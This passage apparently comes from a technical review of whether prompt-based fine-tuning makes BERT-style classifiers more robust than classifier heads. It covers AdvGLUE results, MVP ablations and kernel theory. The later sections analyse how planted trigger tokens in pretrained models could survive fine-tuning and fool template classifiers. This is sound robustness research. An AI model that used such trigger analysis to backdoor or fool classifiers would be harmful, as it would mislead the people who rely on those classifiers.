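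On both tasks, LM-BFF had its lowest adversarial score and its largest drop with 64 examples per class, the number used in the main comparison. It did noticeably better with 256 per class. On MNLI, its adversarial score of 53.6% was then higher than the full-data head's 51.8%, although it was trained on 768 examples and the head on 392,702. On SST-2, it was still almost four points behind the full-data head.

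Larger versions of ALBERT also did better. From the smallest version (12 million parameters) to the largest, LM-BFF's adversarial score rose from 34.2% to 54.1% on SST-2 and from 32.9% to 47.1% on MNLI. The relative drop on SST-2 shrank from 60% to 42%. On MNLI it varied between 35% and 42% without a clear trend, because clean accuracy rose about as fast as adversarial accuracy.

### The choice of backbone

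Nookala and colleagues also trained LM-BFF on BERT-large and RoBERTa-large. They did not train heads on these models, but Wang and colleagues had already published AdvGLUE scores for full-data heads on the same backbones. Putting the two sets of adversarial scores side by side gives a comparison that neither paper makes:

| Backbone | SST-2, full-data head | SST-2, LM-BFF | MNLI, full-data head | MNLI, LM-BFF |
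|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 33.0 | 29.9 | 28.7 | 35.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 58.5 | 58.8 | 50.8 | 53.5 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 66.8 | 54.1 | 51.8 | 51.6 |

With RoBERTa, LM-BFF trained on 64 examples per class matched the classifier head trained on the full data on SST-2 and beat it by almost three points on MNLI. Its relative drop was also smaller on both SST-2 (37% against 39%) and MNLI (31% against 43%). LM-BFF might have looked at least as robust as full fine-tuning if Nookala and colleagues had chosen RoBERTa for their main experiment.

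A likely reason is that many AdvGLUE texts were included only if they fooled a RoBERTa classifier trained on all of GLUE, which lowers the scores of other classifiers of that type. This filter may have less effect on a RoBERTa model trained on 128 examples with a template, and it should affect ALBERT less in either case. The table fits this explanation only roughly, since classifier-head fine-tuning scored higher than prompt-based fine-tuning with BERT on SST-2.

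Small differences in the table mean little, because LM-BFF's score on ALBERT varied by 4.5 points between two experiments that apparently used the same settings. It was 51.6% in the backbone experiment, which the table reports, and 47.1% in the main experiment.

### Later tests on AdvGLUE

No later study seems to have independently repeated the comparison between templates and heads on AdvGLUE. The closest is *SecPE* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which combines several templates while keeping the text encrypted, so that the company running the model can't read it. For comparison, it lists unencrypted results for LM-BFF and PET on the same six tasks, again with ALBERT-xxlarge. Of these 24 scores, 22 are identical to those of Nookala and colleagues, and the other two are identical to iPET's clean scores on RTE and QNLI. The scores are almost certainly copied, so they add no support to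 the original finding. *SecPE* also doesn't test a classifier head.

Ackermann and Ohmer (2023), in *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning*, tested a neighbouring method. Prompt tuning leaves the whole model unchanged and learns only a short series of input vectors, here 100, that it places before the text. The researchers used AdvGLUE's small public development set, and their accuracies were as follows:

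| Task | RoBERTa-base, clean → adversarial | T5-base, clean → adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 98.7% → 45.3% | 94.0% → 45.4% |
| QQP | 87.1% → 37.2% | 88.7% → 59.2% |
| QNLI | 90.4% → 45.1% | 92.4% → 60.1% |

Leaving the pretrained weights untouched did not protect these classifiers. RoBERTa fell below chance on all three tasks. Ackermann and Ohmer describe T5 as somewhat more robust. They suggest this is because the neurons whose activity best predicts the right answer on clean text remain among the most predictive on adversarial text in T5, but not in RoBERTa. However, T5's 59.2% on QQP is about the same as the 59.0% it would score by always answering "not equivalent". The stand-in models used to filter the examples also included RoBERTa but not T5, so the filter could account for part of the difference. The experiment had no classifier head for comparison, so it can't rank the two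 fine-tuning methods.

Other studies have shifted to models that need no fine-tuning. *Robustness Over Time* (2023), for example, uses AdvGLUE to test successive versions of GPT models with prompts alone. The latest entry on the AdvGLUE leaderboard dates from July 2022, and the top score is 65.5%.

A more informative comparison has been possible since January 2024, when the organisers released the full test set and labelled each example with its attack. Wang and colleagues found that the full-data ALBERT head scored between 60% and 73% on the five kinds of word-level change, but only 27% to 46% on the texts written by people, many of which test reasoning about numbers, negation or the order of events. Nookala and colleagues report only totals for each task. If templates help mainly against word substitution, as Raman and colleagues' results suggest, the advantage should appear in the word-level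 half of AdvGLUE but could easily not show in the total.

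## Ablation experiments: which part of prompting makes the difference

MVP differs from an ordinary classifier head in the text it adds, the position it reads, the output layers it uses and the number of predictions it averages. Any of these could explain its higher accuracy under word substitution. Raman and colleagues looked for the cause with ablations, which remove or replace one part of a method at a time. They used RoBERTa-base, the full training sets of BoolQ and AG News, and two of their four attacks, TextFooler and TextBugger. Each score is an average over three training runs.

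### One to four templates

The table gives accuracy in percent as the number of templates grows. In the last row, each class also has four label words instead of one.

| Classifier | BoolQ, clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | AG News, clean | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual head | 80.6 | 28.2 | 38.3 | 94.5 | 42.9 | 61.8 |
| 1 template | 81.9 | 35.9 | 44.6 | 94.6 | 48.6 | 67.3 |
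| 2 templates | 82.3 | 37.4 | 46.4 | 94.5 | 50.8 | 67.8 |
| 3 templates | 82.1 | 40.8 | 49.5 | 94.2 | 48.4 | 66.2 |
| 4 templates | 82.0 | 42.9 | 49.8 | 94.3 | 51.4 | 68.7 |
| 4 templates, 4 label words | 81.6 | 46.1 | 53.0 | 93.6 | 54.0 | 69.8 |

Prompt-based fine-tuning beats classifier-head fine-tuning by 5.5 to 7.7 points with one template and by 6.9 to 14.7 points with four. Raman and colleagues describe a "steady improvement" as they add templates, which is true on BoolQ but not on AG News, where both attacks did more damage with three templates than with two. Chance may explain the dip under TextFooler, since it is smaller than the variation between training runs.

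For what appears to be the same four-template classifier, accuracy on BoolQ under TextBugger is 49.8% in the ablation but 46.8% in the main results. If the lower figure is correct, going from one template to four adds 2.2 points instead of 5.2.

The wording of the template mattered little. On BoolQ, the four templates used one at a time scored between 35.9% and 38.5% under TextFooler, with an average of 37.2%. One of them, a bare [MASK] after the text, scored 36.1%. A nonsense template, "Ruby emerald [MASK]", scored 36.8%. The one-template row of the table matches the scores for "I think [MASK]", the weakest of the four, which makes the benefit of adding templates look somewhat larger than it is. Using four templates gained 7.0 points over that one, but 5.7 over the average single template and 4.4 over the best.

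Raman and colleagues suggest that averaging makes the classifier harder to fool because the attacker has to change the combined score. Let *s_k(y)* be the score of the correct class with template *k*, and *s_k(y′)* the score of a wrong one. With *K* templates, the prediction stays correct against *y′* as long as the average margin is positive:

$$\bar m = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(s_k(y) - s_k(y')\big) > 0$$

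Suppose all four margins are 2, and a substitution lowers one to −1. A classifier with only that template would be wrong, but the average margin is still 1.25. The protection is limited because all four templates use the same backbone, and a substitution that lowers one margin will often lower the others. The attacker also sees the averaged output and can search for words that lower all the margins together.

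Averaging at test time may not fully explain the benefit of using four templates. MVP also trains with all four, so the model sees each example in four different forms. Raman and colleagues did not test a model trained with four templates and used with one, which would have separated the effect of training from that of averaging. The extra templates slow classification modestly. Classifying 2,000 film reviews took 35.7 seconds with four templates, 24.5 seconds with one and 23.3 seconds with a classifier head.

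### Averaging scores and counting votes

Ensembles can also look more robust than they are. Some defences classify many randomly altered copies of a text and combine the predictions. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compares averaging the class scores with counting each copy's prediction as a vote. The table gives accuracy under the TextFooler attack for BERT classifiers on AG News, where an undefended classifier scored 19.1%.

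| Defence | Averaged scores | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER (random synonyms) | 31.8% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK (5% of words masked) | 21.5% | 68.6% |
| RanMASK (90% of words masked) | 37.9% | 47.9% |

Voting seems to add as much as 47 points. But changing one word rarely changes the vote count, so voting hides the signal TextFooler needs, much as extreme confidence does. The researchers therefore recommend averaging the scores when testing a defence against such attacks. MVP averages them, so this problem does not explain its gain from template ensembling.

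Outside adversarial testing, *Mind Your Format (2024)* recommends template ensembling for models that classify from a few examples in the prompt, because it reduces how much clean accuracy varies with the choice of template. Small ensembles could still lose accuracy when they included a poor template, which might also have happened with three templates on AG News.

### Several label words, random names and empty slots

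One ablation used four label words per class, so "true", "correct", "valid" and "accurate" all stood for a positive answer on BoolQ. With four templates, the extra label words raised robust accuracy by 1.1 to 3.2 points and slightly lowered clean accuracy. With a single template on BoolQ, they raised accuracy under TextFooler from 35.9% to 37.4%, a much smaller gain than adding three templates gave.

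The meaning of the label words barely affected robustness. Raman and colleagues replaced them with names, such as "jack" and "john", and kept the four templates. Under TextFooler, accuracy fell from 42.9% to 42.1% on BoolQ and from 51.4% to 50.3% on AG News. They write that the choice of words changed robust accuracy by less than one point, but the difference is 1.1 points on AG News and 1.7 points on BoolQ under TextBugger.

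They also tried empty slots, which are entries in RoBERTa's vocabulary that don't correspond to any word. This gave 41.2% on BoolQ under TextFooler, 13 points above the usual classifier head. With a full training set, the model can evidently learn to associate almost any vocabulary entry with a class. Few-shot classifiers are more sensitive to this choice, as Gao and colleagues found when they swapped "great" and "terrible".

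### Four changes to the head

The remaining variants of the pretrained model predict from the [CLS] vector, as a classifier head does, but change how the classifier converts that vector into class scores.

**ProjectCLS** removes RoBERTa's random dense layer, which holds nearly all of the new weights, and keeps only the final projection.

**CLSPrompt** scores the label words with the pretrained word-output layers, as MVP does, but from the vector at [CLS]. It adds no new layer.

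**LPFT**, short for "linear probe, then fine-tune", has the same layers as ProjectCLS but gives the projection a better starting point. The researchers first freeze the backbone and fit a logistic regression to its [CLS] vectors. They then copy the fitted weights into the projection and fine-tune the whole model.

**DenseLPFT** starts from the same fitted projection but puts a random dense layer in front of it.

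| Variant | BoolQ, TextFooler | BoolQ, TextBugger | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, TextBugger | Average gain over usual head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual head | 28.2 | 38.3 | 42.9 | 61.8 | – |
| ProjectCLS | 37.4 | 45.6 | 46.7 | 65.2 | 5.9 |
| CLSPrompt | 36.5 | 46.0 | 47.2 | 66.7 | 6.3 |
| LPFT | 37.5 | 46.4 | 46.5 | 67.2 | 6.6 |
| DenseLPFT | 33.9 | 42.6 | 44.2 | 64.5 | 3.5 |

All four variants were more robust than the usual head on both datasets, at about the same clean accuracy. However, the paper's text overstates some of the gains. It gives ProjectCLS and CLSPrompt an average advantage of about 8%, which is right for BoolQ but not for the two datasets together. It also describes DenseLPFT as over 10% more robust than the usual head, but DenseLPFT's largest gain in the table is 5.7 points.

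ProjectCLS, CLSPrompt and LPFT do about equally well. ProjectCLS starts with a random projection and LPFT with a fitted one, yet LPFT is less than a point better on average, so the few random weights in the projection seem to do little harm. CLSPrompt has a dense layer as large as the one in the usual head, but its weights are pretrained. This suggests that a dense layer is harmful only if it starts out random.

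### Models without pretraining

Raman and colleagues also trained RoBERTa from random weights, once with the usual head and once with a single template.

| Without pretraining | BoolQ, clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | AG News, clean | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual head | 67.0 | 14.8 | 17.5 | 89.5 | 13.4 | 19.4 |
| 1 template | 67.5 | 11.7 | 14.9 | 90.1 | 12.2 | 20.6 |

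The template's advantage disappeared. Raman and colleagues write that the head did better. It did in three of the four tests under attack, but most of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs. Both classifiers were also so fragile that any difference between them would be hard to see. On BoolQ they had barely learned the task, since always answering "yes" would be correct about 62% of the time.

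A later study, *Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained two kinds of classifier from scratch on nine datasets. One kind had a linear head. The other learned to fill in randomly masked words in the labelled texts, then classified a new text by filling the blank in "The label is [MASK]". The researchers measured robustness as the amount of random noise they had to add to the inputs to lower the F1 score by 10%.

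| Model and type of noise | Linear head | Masked-word classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, tokens deleted | 51.1% | 34.4% |
| 12 layers, tokens replaced | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| 6 layers, tokens deleted | 47.8% | 46.7% |
| 6 layers, tokens replaced | 37.8% | 32.2% |

The masked-word classifier was less robust in all four tests, although its 12-layer version was the most accurate model on clean text when it had plenty of data. Filling in blanks alone therefore doesn't make a classifier robust. But the noise was random, not chosen by an attacker to do the most damage, and unlike in prompt-based fine-tuning, the masked-word classifier had to learn to predict every word in the text as well as the label.

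### Two explanations

Raman and colleagues attribute the weakness of the usual head to two causes. The first is its random new parameters. While these weights are still wrong, fine-tuning may distort useful features in the backbone to compensate for them. The head variants support this explanation. The most direct evidence comes from LPFT and DenseLPFT, which differ only in the random dense layer. Adding that layer lowered scores by 2.3 to 3.8 points.

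The second explanation is a mismatch between the new task and pretraining, which a template avoids. Raman and colleagues support this with the test on models without pretraining. But both explanations predict that result, because without pretraining there is no match to preserve and there are no useful features for a random layer to distort. Raman and colleagues note that the random-parameter explanation applies only to pretrained models.

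Their other argument for the second explanation uses the random label words. Before fine-tuning, the link between "jack" and an answer to a BoolQ question is as arbitrary as a new projection, so if random parameters alone explained the vulnerability, this version of MVP should be about as vulnerable as ProjectCLS. But it scored 42.1% on BoolQ under TextFooler, and ProjectCLS scored 37.4%. They attribute the 4.7-point difference to the match with pretraining. However, this version of MVP averages over four templates, while ProjectCLS makes only one prediction, so the comparison again changes two things at once.

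A useful test would be to add a randomly initialized dense layer to MVP while keeping its templates. Raman and colleagues write in the introduction that adding "uninitialized parameters" to MVP sharply reduces its robustness, but none of their tables includes such an experiment. Their closest experiment uses empty vocabulary slots, which lowered accuracy by 1.7 points.

The MVP paper also compares the methods without an attacker, training RoBERTa on 1,000 examples from one of five sentiment datasets and testing it on all five. MVP averaged 89.7%, LPFT 88.3% and the standard classifier head 87.6%. The paper interprets MVP's lead over LPFT as a further benefit of matching the pretraining task. Template ensembling could also explain that lead if MVP used its usual four templates here.

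### One template compared with a simple head

Comparing MVP with one template to ProjectCLS measures the template's contribution more fairly, because neither has a random dense layer or averages over templates. The next table uses the ablation scores to divide MVP's gain under TextFooler into three steps. For BoolQ, the one-template score is the average score of the four templates tested separately.

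| Step | BoolQ | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Usual head to ProjectCLS | 28.2 → 37.4 (+9.2) | 42.9 → 46.7 (+3.8) |
| ProjectCLS to one template | 37.4 → 37.2 (−0.2) | 46.7 → 48.6 (+1.9) |
| One template to four | 37.2 → 42.9 (+5.7) | 48.6 → 51.4 (+2.8) |
| Total | +14.7 | +8.5 |

On BoolQ, replacing a simple head with a template made no difference. On AG News it added about two points, but each method varied by more than one point between runs. Results under TextBugger were similar, with one template scoring a point lower than ProjectCLS on BoolQ and 2.1 points higher on AG News. Most of MVP's advantage over the usual head on RoBERTa therefore comes from using a simpler head and several predictions, neither of which requires filling in a blank. A developer who wants to keep a classifier head could get much of the benefit by removing one layer.

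The third step might not be specific to templates either. Raman and colleagues did not test an ensemble of classifier heads, so it is unclear whether averaging the predictions of four heads would help as much.

### Batch size and the results on BERT

The first step in the table may reflect more than the effect of the dense layer. DenseLPFT has a random dense layer like the one in the usual head, yet it was 3.5 points more robust on average. Its fitted projection is unlikely to explain the difference, because the researchers fitted it to the backbone's own [CLS] vectors, but in DenseLPFT it receives vectors that a random layer has already transformed.

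Batch size is another possible reason, because the usual head had larger batches than MVP and the paper doesn't give the batch size for the other variants. The example command published with the code uses MVP's batch size of 8, and users run another variant by changing only the method's name. If Raman and colleagues trained the head variants this way, these models also had more frequent weight updates than the usual head. LPFT and DenseLPFT presumably had the same batch size, so the 3.1-point average difference between them is a safer estimate of the harm done by the dense layer than the 5.9-point difference between ProjectCLS and the usual head.

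MVP's gain of about six points on BERT-base also suggests that the account is incomplete, because BERT's single-layer head should behave like ProjectCLS. The next table compares MVP with the simple head available for each backbone, on the same four tests used in the ablations.

| MVP's gain over a single-layer head | RoBERTa (ProjectCLS) | BERT (usual head) |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, TextFooler | 5.5 | 9.3 |
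| BoolQ, TextBugger | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| AG News, TextFooler | 4.7 | 8.8 |
| AG News, TextBugger | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| Average | 4.5 | 8.2 |

MVP has an extra gain of 3.7 points on BERT, but the two columns should be similar if the dense layer and template ensembling were the whole explanation. The template may help BERT more than RoBERTa, or BERT may benefit more from averaging, but the researchers did not run the ablations on BERT.

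Batch size could also explain this difference, because ProjectCLS may have been trained with the same small batches as MVP, while BERT's usual head was not. The unexplained gain on BERT is also close to the 3.5 points by which DenseLPFT beat the usual head. This is only a guess based on two differences of similar size, and training the usual head with batches of 8 would test it.

### Head design in other models

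How much robustness is lost by using a classifier head may also depend on model size. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested OPT, a family of models that predict the next word. They trained each model to classify IMDB film reviews, either with a classifier head or by producing the word "positive" or "negative". Their attack uses gradients to choose which words to replace and their replacements.

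| Model size (parameters) | Robust accuracy, no head | Robust accuracy, head | Attack success, no head | Attack success, head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 66.4% | 62.2% | 23.0% | 31.5% |
| 350 million | 69.2% | 66.4% | 19.2% | 27.4% |
| 1.3 billion | 75.2% | 76.2% | 18.6% | 18.2% |
| 2.7 billion | 76.5% | 77.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| 6.7 billion | 78.6% | 77.7% | 16.4% | 17.6% |
| 13 billion | 80.2% | 78.8% | 15.0% | 16.4% |

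The two smallest models were clearly more vulnerable when fine-tuned with a classifier head. The attack success rates exaggerate this difference because the classifier-head models started with higher clean accuracy. From 1.3 billion parameters upwards, the two methods were within 1.4 points of each other in robust accuracy, and neither was consistently more robust. Raman and colleagues tested only models below a billion parameters, so their gains may not carry over to larger ones.

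Yang and colleagues suspect that classifier heads did worse because their attack finds the best direction more easily when the model ends in a classifier layer. If so, part of the difference comes from the choice of attack. For at least two of the model sizes, the scores without a head are identical to the paper's scores for LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The results may therefore not apply to full fine-tuning.

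Work on images gives mixed support for fitting the head first. In *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks (2022)*, this method was about as robust as ordinary fine-tuning on all but one dataset in one set of experiments, but had the highest robust accuracy on every dataset in another. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning (2023)* added a randomly initialised linear head to an already robust backbone. On one dataset, adversarially training only the head gave better robustness than methods that also changed the backbone. The random head did not prevent a good result there, perhaps because the backbone could not change to accommodate it.

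*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective (2024)* measured the backbone features of language models before and after fine-tuning, and found that they generally changed less when the head had been fitted first.

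## Theory: how far fine-tuning moves the model from its pretrained state

Prompt-based fine-tuning may change the backbone less than classifier-head fine-tuning does. The finished classifier would then keep more of both the useful features and the weaknesses that the backbone acquired in pretraining, which could explain why templates do well against word substitution and badly against universal triggers.

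Two lines of theory are relevant to this idea. One describes how a randomly initialized classifier head damages pretrained features, and the other describes when fine-tuning changes a model so little that a linear approximation is enough. Both come from work on ordinary accuracy, not on adversarial attacks.

### Feature distortion

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) examines why training only the head of an image classifier often gave better results than training the whole network when the test images differed in kind from the training set, such as photographs when the training set contained sketches. Training the whole network worked better on images like those in the training set.

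To find the cause, they analysed a simplified network with two layers. A matrix *B* turns the input *x* into features, and a head *v* turns the features into an output, *v*ᵀ*Bx*. Training minimises the squared difference between this output and the correct value *y*. The gradient for the feature layer is

$$\nabla_B \mathcal{L} = 2\sum_i \big(v^{\top}Bx_i - y_i\big)\, v\, x_i^{\top}$$

The features change more when the current error is larger. They change along the head's current weights, so a random head moves them in a random direction just when the error is largest. Because of the factor *xᵢ*ᵀ, *B* changes only for input directions that occur in the training data.

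An invented example with a single feature shows how fine-tuning can distort a perfect pretrained feature. The correct output is 0.6*x*₁ + 0.8*x*₂, and pretraining has already found this exact combination, so the ideal head multiplies it by 1. Every training input has *x*₂ = 0. If the head starts at 0.1, the output for (1, 0) is 0.06 instead of 0.6. Training raises both the head and the feature's first weight until the error is gone, but the second weight doesn't change because *x*₂ is always 0. With very small steps, training ends with a head of 0.67 and feature weights of 0.89 and 0.8. The output for (1, 0) is now correct, since 0.67 × 0.89 ≈ 0.6, but the output for (0, 1) is 0.67 × 0.8 ≈ 0.54 instead of 0.8.

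Fitting the head first avoids this. With the feature held fixed, the head reaches 1 and the error falls to zero, so full fine-tuning has nothing left to correct. Raman and colleagues tested this procedure under the name LPFT.

Kumar and colleagues prove that random heads cause such errors in their simplified networks when the pretrained features are good and the test data include directions missing from the training data. Their lower bound on the error holds at every moment of training, so stopping early can't solve the problem. The bound rises with the mismatch between the initial head *v*₀ and the ideal head *v*⋆:

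$$\varphi^2 = \big|(v_0^{\top}v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^{\top}v_\star)^2\big|$$

In the example, φ² is 0.99 for the head that starts at 0.1 and zero for the fitted head.

Real image classifiers behaved much as the theory predicts. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Training | Images like the training set | Images of another kind |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network, random head | 85.1 | 59.3 |
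| Head only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Head first, then whole network | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Kumar and colleagues also measured how far the features moved on a set of animal photographs. Ordinary fine-tuning moved them by an average distance of 0.0188 for familiar kinds of animal and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones. Fitting the head first reduced these distances to 0.0011 and 0.0009.

The gradient formula suggests that fine-tuning should mostly preserve the backbone's response to a trigger phrase unlike anything in the training data, whichever output layer the classifier has, because such a phrase resembles a direction missing from that data. The paper doesn't discuss this implication, but it would explain why Zhang and colleagues' planted tokens survived fine-tuning with a classifier head. However, the formula describes a linear network. In the real network, features of unfamiliar animals moved 89% as far as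 those of familiar ones.

### Fitting the head first in a language model

Tomihari and Sato extended the analysis to language models in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*. They treat fine-tuning as one small step of gradient descent on the whole training set, which gives the following change in the features φ of a text *x*:

$$\phi^{\text{FT}}(x) - \phi_0(x) = \eta\sum_{i}\Theta^{\phi}(x,x_i)\,V_0^{\top}\delta_i$$

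Here η is the learning rate, *V*₀ is the initial head, and δᵢ is the difference between the correct label of training text *xᵢ* and the predicted probabilities. Θ measures how strongly a training step on *xᵢ* affects the features of *x*. As in Kumar and colleagues' formula, the features move less when the initial error is smaller.

The size of the head's weights also affects how far the features move. As the weights grow, the change in features grows in proportion, but the resulting change in class scores grows with the square of their size. A classifier with a large head can therefore correct its scores without changing the backbone much. Fitting the head first makes its weights much larger. On RTE, it raised their norm (overall size) from 0.78 to 31.0, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 0.78. When Tomihari and Sato rescaled the heads directly, larger heads almost always led to smaller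 feature changes.

Their experiments used RoBERTa-base, the model Raman and colleagues used in their ablations. With LoRA on RTE, the features moved by 10.6 when training started from a random head and by 4.6 when it started from a fitted one.

A large head can also make a classifier overconfident, which matters for robustness tests. On RTE, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy was 64 points after fitting the head first (LPFT) and 53 points after ordinary fine-tuning, although the average gap was about the same (22 and 21 points). Raina and colleagues showed that extreme confidence can hide the signal that TextFooler needs, so part of LPFT's advantage under that attack might not reflect real robustness.

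The same formula applies to a template classifier if *V*₀ stands for the label words' rows in the word-output matrix. Fine-tuning with a template should then move the features less if the template's predictions are already good.

### The neural tangent kernel

Malladi and colleagues studied when prompt-based fine-tuning stays close to its starting point in a stricter sense. Let *fₜ*(ξ) be the score that the model gives to a text ξ after *t* training steps, for instance the score of "great". The gradient of this score, *gₜ*(ξ), shows how it would respond to a small change in each weight. The neural tangent kernel compares two texts by taking the inner product of their gradients in the pretrained model, where *t* is 0:

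$$K(\xi,\xi') = g_0(\xi)^{\top} g_0(\xi')$$

If the kernel is large for two texts, a training step on one will change the score of the other a great deal.

Training shows kernel behaviour if it meets two conditions. Under *linearization*, each step changes the weights θ so little that the gradient predicts the change in the score:

$$f_t(\xi) - f_{t-1}(\xi) \approx g_{t-1}(\xi)^{\top}(\theta_t-\theta_{t-1})$$

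Under *fixed features*, the gradients stay about the same throughout training, so *gₜ*(ξ) ≈ *g₀*(ξ). "Features" here means these gradients, not the hidden vectors that Kumar and colleagues measured.

A step of gradient descent on text ξₜ changes the weights by −ηχₜ*gₜ₋₁*(ξₜ), where χₜ is the error signal, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score. Putting this into the linearization formula and replacing the current gradients with the original ones gives

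$$f_t(\xi) - f_{t-1}(\xi) \approx -\eta\,\chi_t\,K(\xi,\xi_t)$$

The pretrained model thus fixes in advance how each training text can influence every other text. Training only determines how strongly it does so.

### Why the error signal matters

With the usual cross-entropy loss, the size of the error signal for the correct class equals the total probability the model gives to wrong answers. If the model gives "great" a probability of 0.95 after a favourable review, the signal is 0.05. Malladi and colleagues call a task natural if this signal goes to zero as the pretrained model becomes infinitely wide. They assume that a wide enough model would fill in blanks perfectly, so a task with a suitable template would be natural. A task with a random head can't be natural, because the head's weights contain no information about the classes, however good the pretrained model is.

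Malladi and colleagues use a three-layer linear network, *f* = *V*ᵀ*WU*ξ, to show how a small error signal, χ, leads to kernel behaviour. They keep *V* fixed, and one training step changes *W* and *U* by amounts proportional to χ. In the new score, the terms containing one of these changes are proportional to χ, and the term containing both is proportional to χ². Only the χ² term departs from the linear approximation. If χ falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the linear terms shrink to a tenth of their size and the χ² term to a hundredth. They prove that, for a natural task, fine-tuning meets both conditions as the width goes to infinity, and their proof covers Transformers.

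Existing models show little sign of the assumed trend. Malladi and colleagues measured the average error signal on nine tasks before fine-tuning, using RoBERTa-base and the wider RoBERTa-large. The mean across tasks was 0.41 for both models. From base to large, the signal fell on four tasks, stayed the same on two and rose on three. RoBERTa-large also has more layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate width. On QNLI, RTE, MRPC and QQP, the signal was between 0.47 and 0.56 in both models, about what random guessing between two classes would give, so a template provides no initial advantage on those tasks.

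### Results on 14 tasks

The researchers then tested for kernel behaviour in RoBERTa-base, with 16 or 64 training examples per class and five random samples of each size. The kernel can classify texts without fine-tuning by comparing each new text with the training texts. If the kernel does much worse than the fine-tuned model, fine-tuning must have changed the model in ways that the linear approximation misses.

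With templates, the kernel reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance on 12 of the 14 tasks, and fine-tuning showed kernel behaviour on eight. On SST-2 with 64 examples per class, the pretrained model scored 79.0%, its linear approximation after training 88.6%, and the fine-tuned model 89.3%. The approximation therefore recovered 93% of the improvement from fine-tuning on SST-2, but only 35% on MNLI.

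The threshold for fixed features was generous. A task passed if the kernel's entries changed on average by less than twice their original size. SST-2 was well within this limit, at 0.66 with 64 examples per class, but AG News also passed at 1.74.

The next table compares the kernel with fine-tuning for both kinds of classifier, again with 64 examples per class. CR contains product reviews, MR contains film reviews, and TREC contains questions to classify by type. Scores are accuracy in percent, except for QQP, which uses F1.

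| Task | Template, fine-tuned | Template, kernel | Head, fine-tuned | Head, kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 89.7 | 89.2 | 85.6 | 77.7 |
| MR | 85.8 | 86.4 | 83.4 | 73.6 |
| CR | 94.3 | 93.7 | 92.7 | 82.6 |
| QNLI | 72.8 | 67.3 | 65.4 | 54.4 |
| RTE | 68.9 | 66.5 | 53.6 | 50.0 |
| QQP | 69.2 | 66.4 | 64.8 | 48.4 |
| AG News | 86.8 | 85.6 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| TREC | 93.2 | 77.8 | 86.8 | 81.9 |

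On the first six tasks, the kernel falls short of fine-tuning by an average of 1.9 points with a template and 9.8 points with a head. This is the best evidence that templates keep fine-tuning closer to the pretrained model. Malladi and colleagues fitted the head before fine-tuning, so a random head can't explain the larger gap.

AG News and TREC don't follow the pattern. The researchers attribute the TREC result to its template, which is only a colon between [MASK] and the question and gives the model little information about the task. They also suspect that the templates for MNLI and SNLI fail because putting "Maybe" between the two sentences is ungrammatical.

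Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) provide indirect evidence from another backbone, BERT. (This Wang is not the lead author of AdvGLUE.) In *Helpful or Harmful Data?*, they estimated how much each training example helps or harms a template classifier. Doing this properly requires fine-tuning the model repeatedly on different subsets, so they used the kernel instead. With 500 training examples, the kernel's estimates correlated at 0.57 to 0.84 with those from actual fine-tuning, depending on the task. The kernel is therefore a useful stand-in for fine-tuning BERT with a template, but the study did not include classifier heads for comparison.

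### How a trigger could survive

Kernel behaviour would let an attacker predict much of what a trigger does to the finished classifier. Let *x′* be a text *x* with the trigger inserted. Adding up the kernel updates for both versions gives

$$f_T(x') - f_T(x) \approx \big[f_0(x') - f_0(x)\big] - \eta\sum_{t}\chi_t\big[K(x',\xi_t) - K(x,\xi_t)\big]$$

where *f*₀ is the score before fine-tuning and *f_T* the score after it. With a template, the first bracket is the trigger's effect on the pretrained model's own word scores, which an attacker can measure without seeing the classifier. The sum is what training adds. It is small if the error signals are small, or if the trigger hardly changes how similar the text is to the training texts. Kernel behaviour alone doesn't guarantee either, so it makes a trigger's survival possible but not certain.

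Invented two-number vectors illustrate how template and head classifiers could differ. A favourable review has the vector (2, 1) before fine-tuning, and a trigger shifts it by (−3, 0.5). In the template classifier, the score for "great" minus the score for "terrible" initially equals the vector's first number, so the trigger changes it from 2 to −1. Fine-tuning then changes the template classifier a little and the head classifier a lot.

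| | Template, vector at [MASK] | Head, vector at [CLS] |
|---|---|---|
| Review before fine-tuning | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Trigger's shift before fine-tuning | (−3, 0.5) | (−3, 0.5) |
| Review after fine-tuning | (2.4, 1) | (1, 4) |
| Trigger's shift after fine-tuning | (−2.9, 0.4) | (−0.5, 0.2) |
| Weights that separate the classes | (1.1, 0.1) | (0.2, 1) |
| Score gap without the trigger | 2.74 | 4.2 |
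| Score gap with the trigger | −0.41 | 4.3 |

A positive gap means a "positive" prediction. The trigger still fools the template classifier, because neither the shift it causes nor the label words' weights have changed much. It has no effect on the head classifier, although it moved the [CLS] vector just as far before fine-tuning.

The numbers for the head are based on the assumption that fine-tuning shrinks the trigger's shift, which Kumar and colleagues' formula gives reason to doubt. If the shift instead stays at (−3, 0.5), the gap is 4.1 and the prediction is still correct, because this head gives little weight to the first number. A head with weights of (1, 0.2) would get the prediction wrong, since the trigger would change its gap from 1.8 to −1.1. The attack may therefore be difficult because nobody knows the head's weights during the search, rather than because fine-tuning has removed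 the weakness.

### Measurements of feature change

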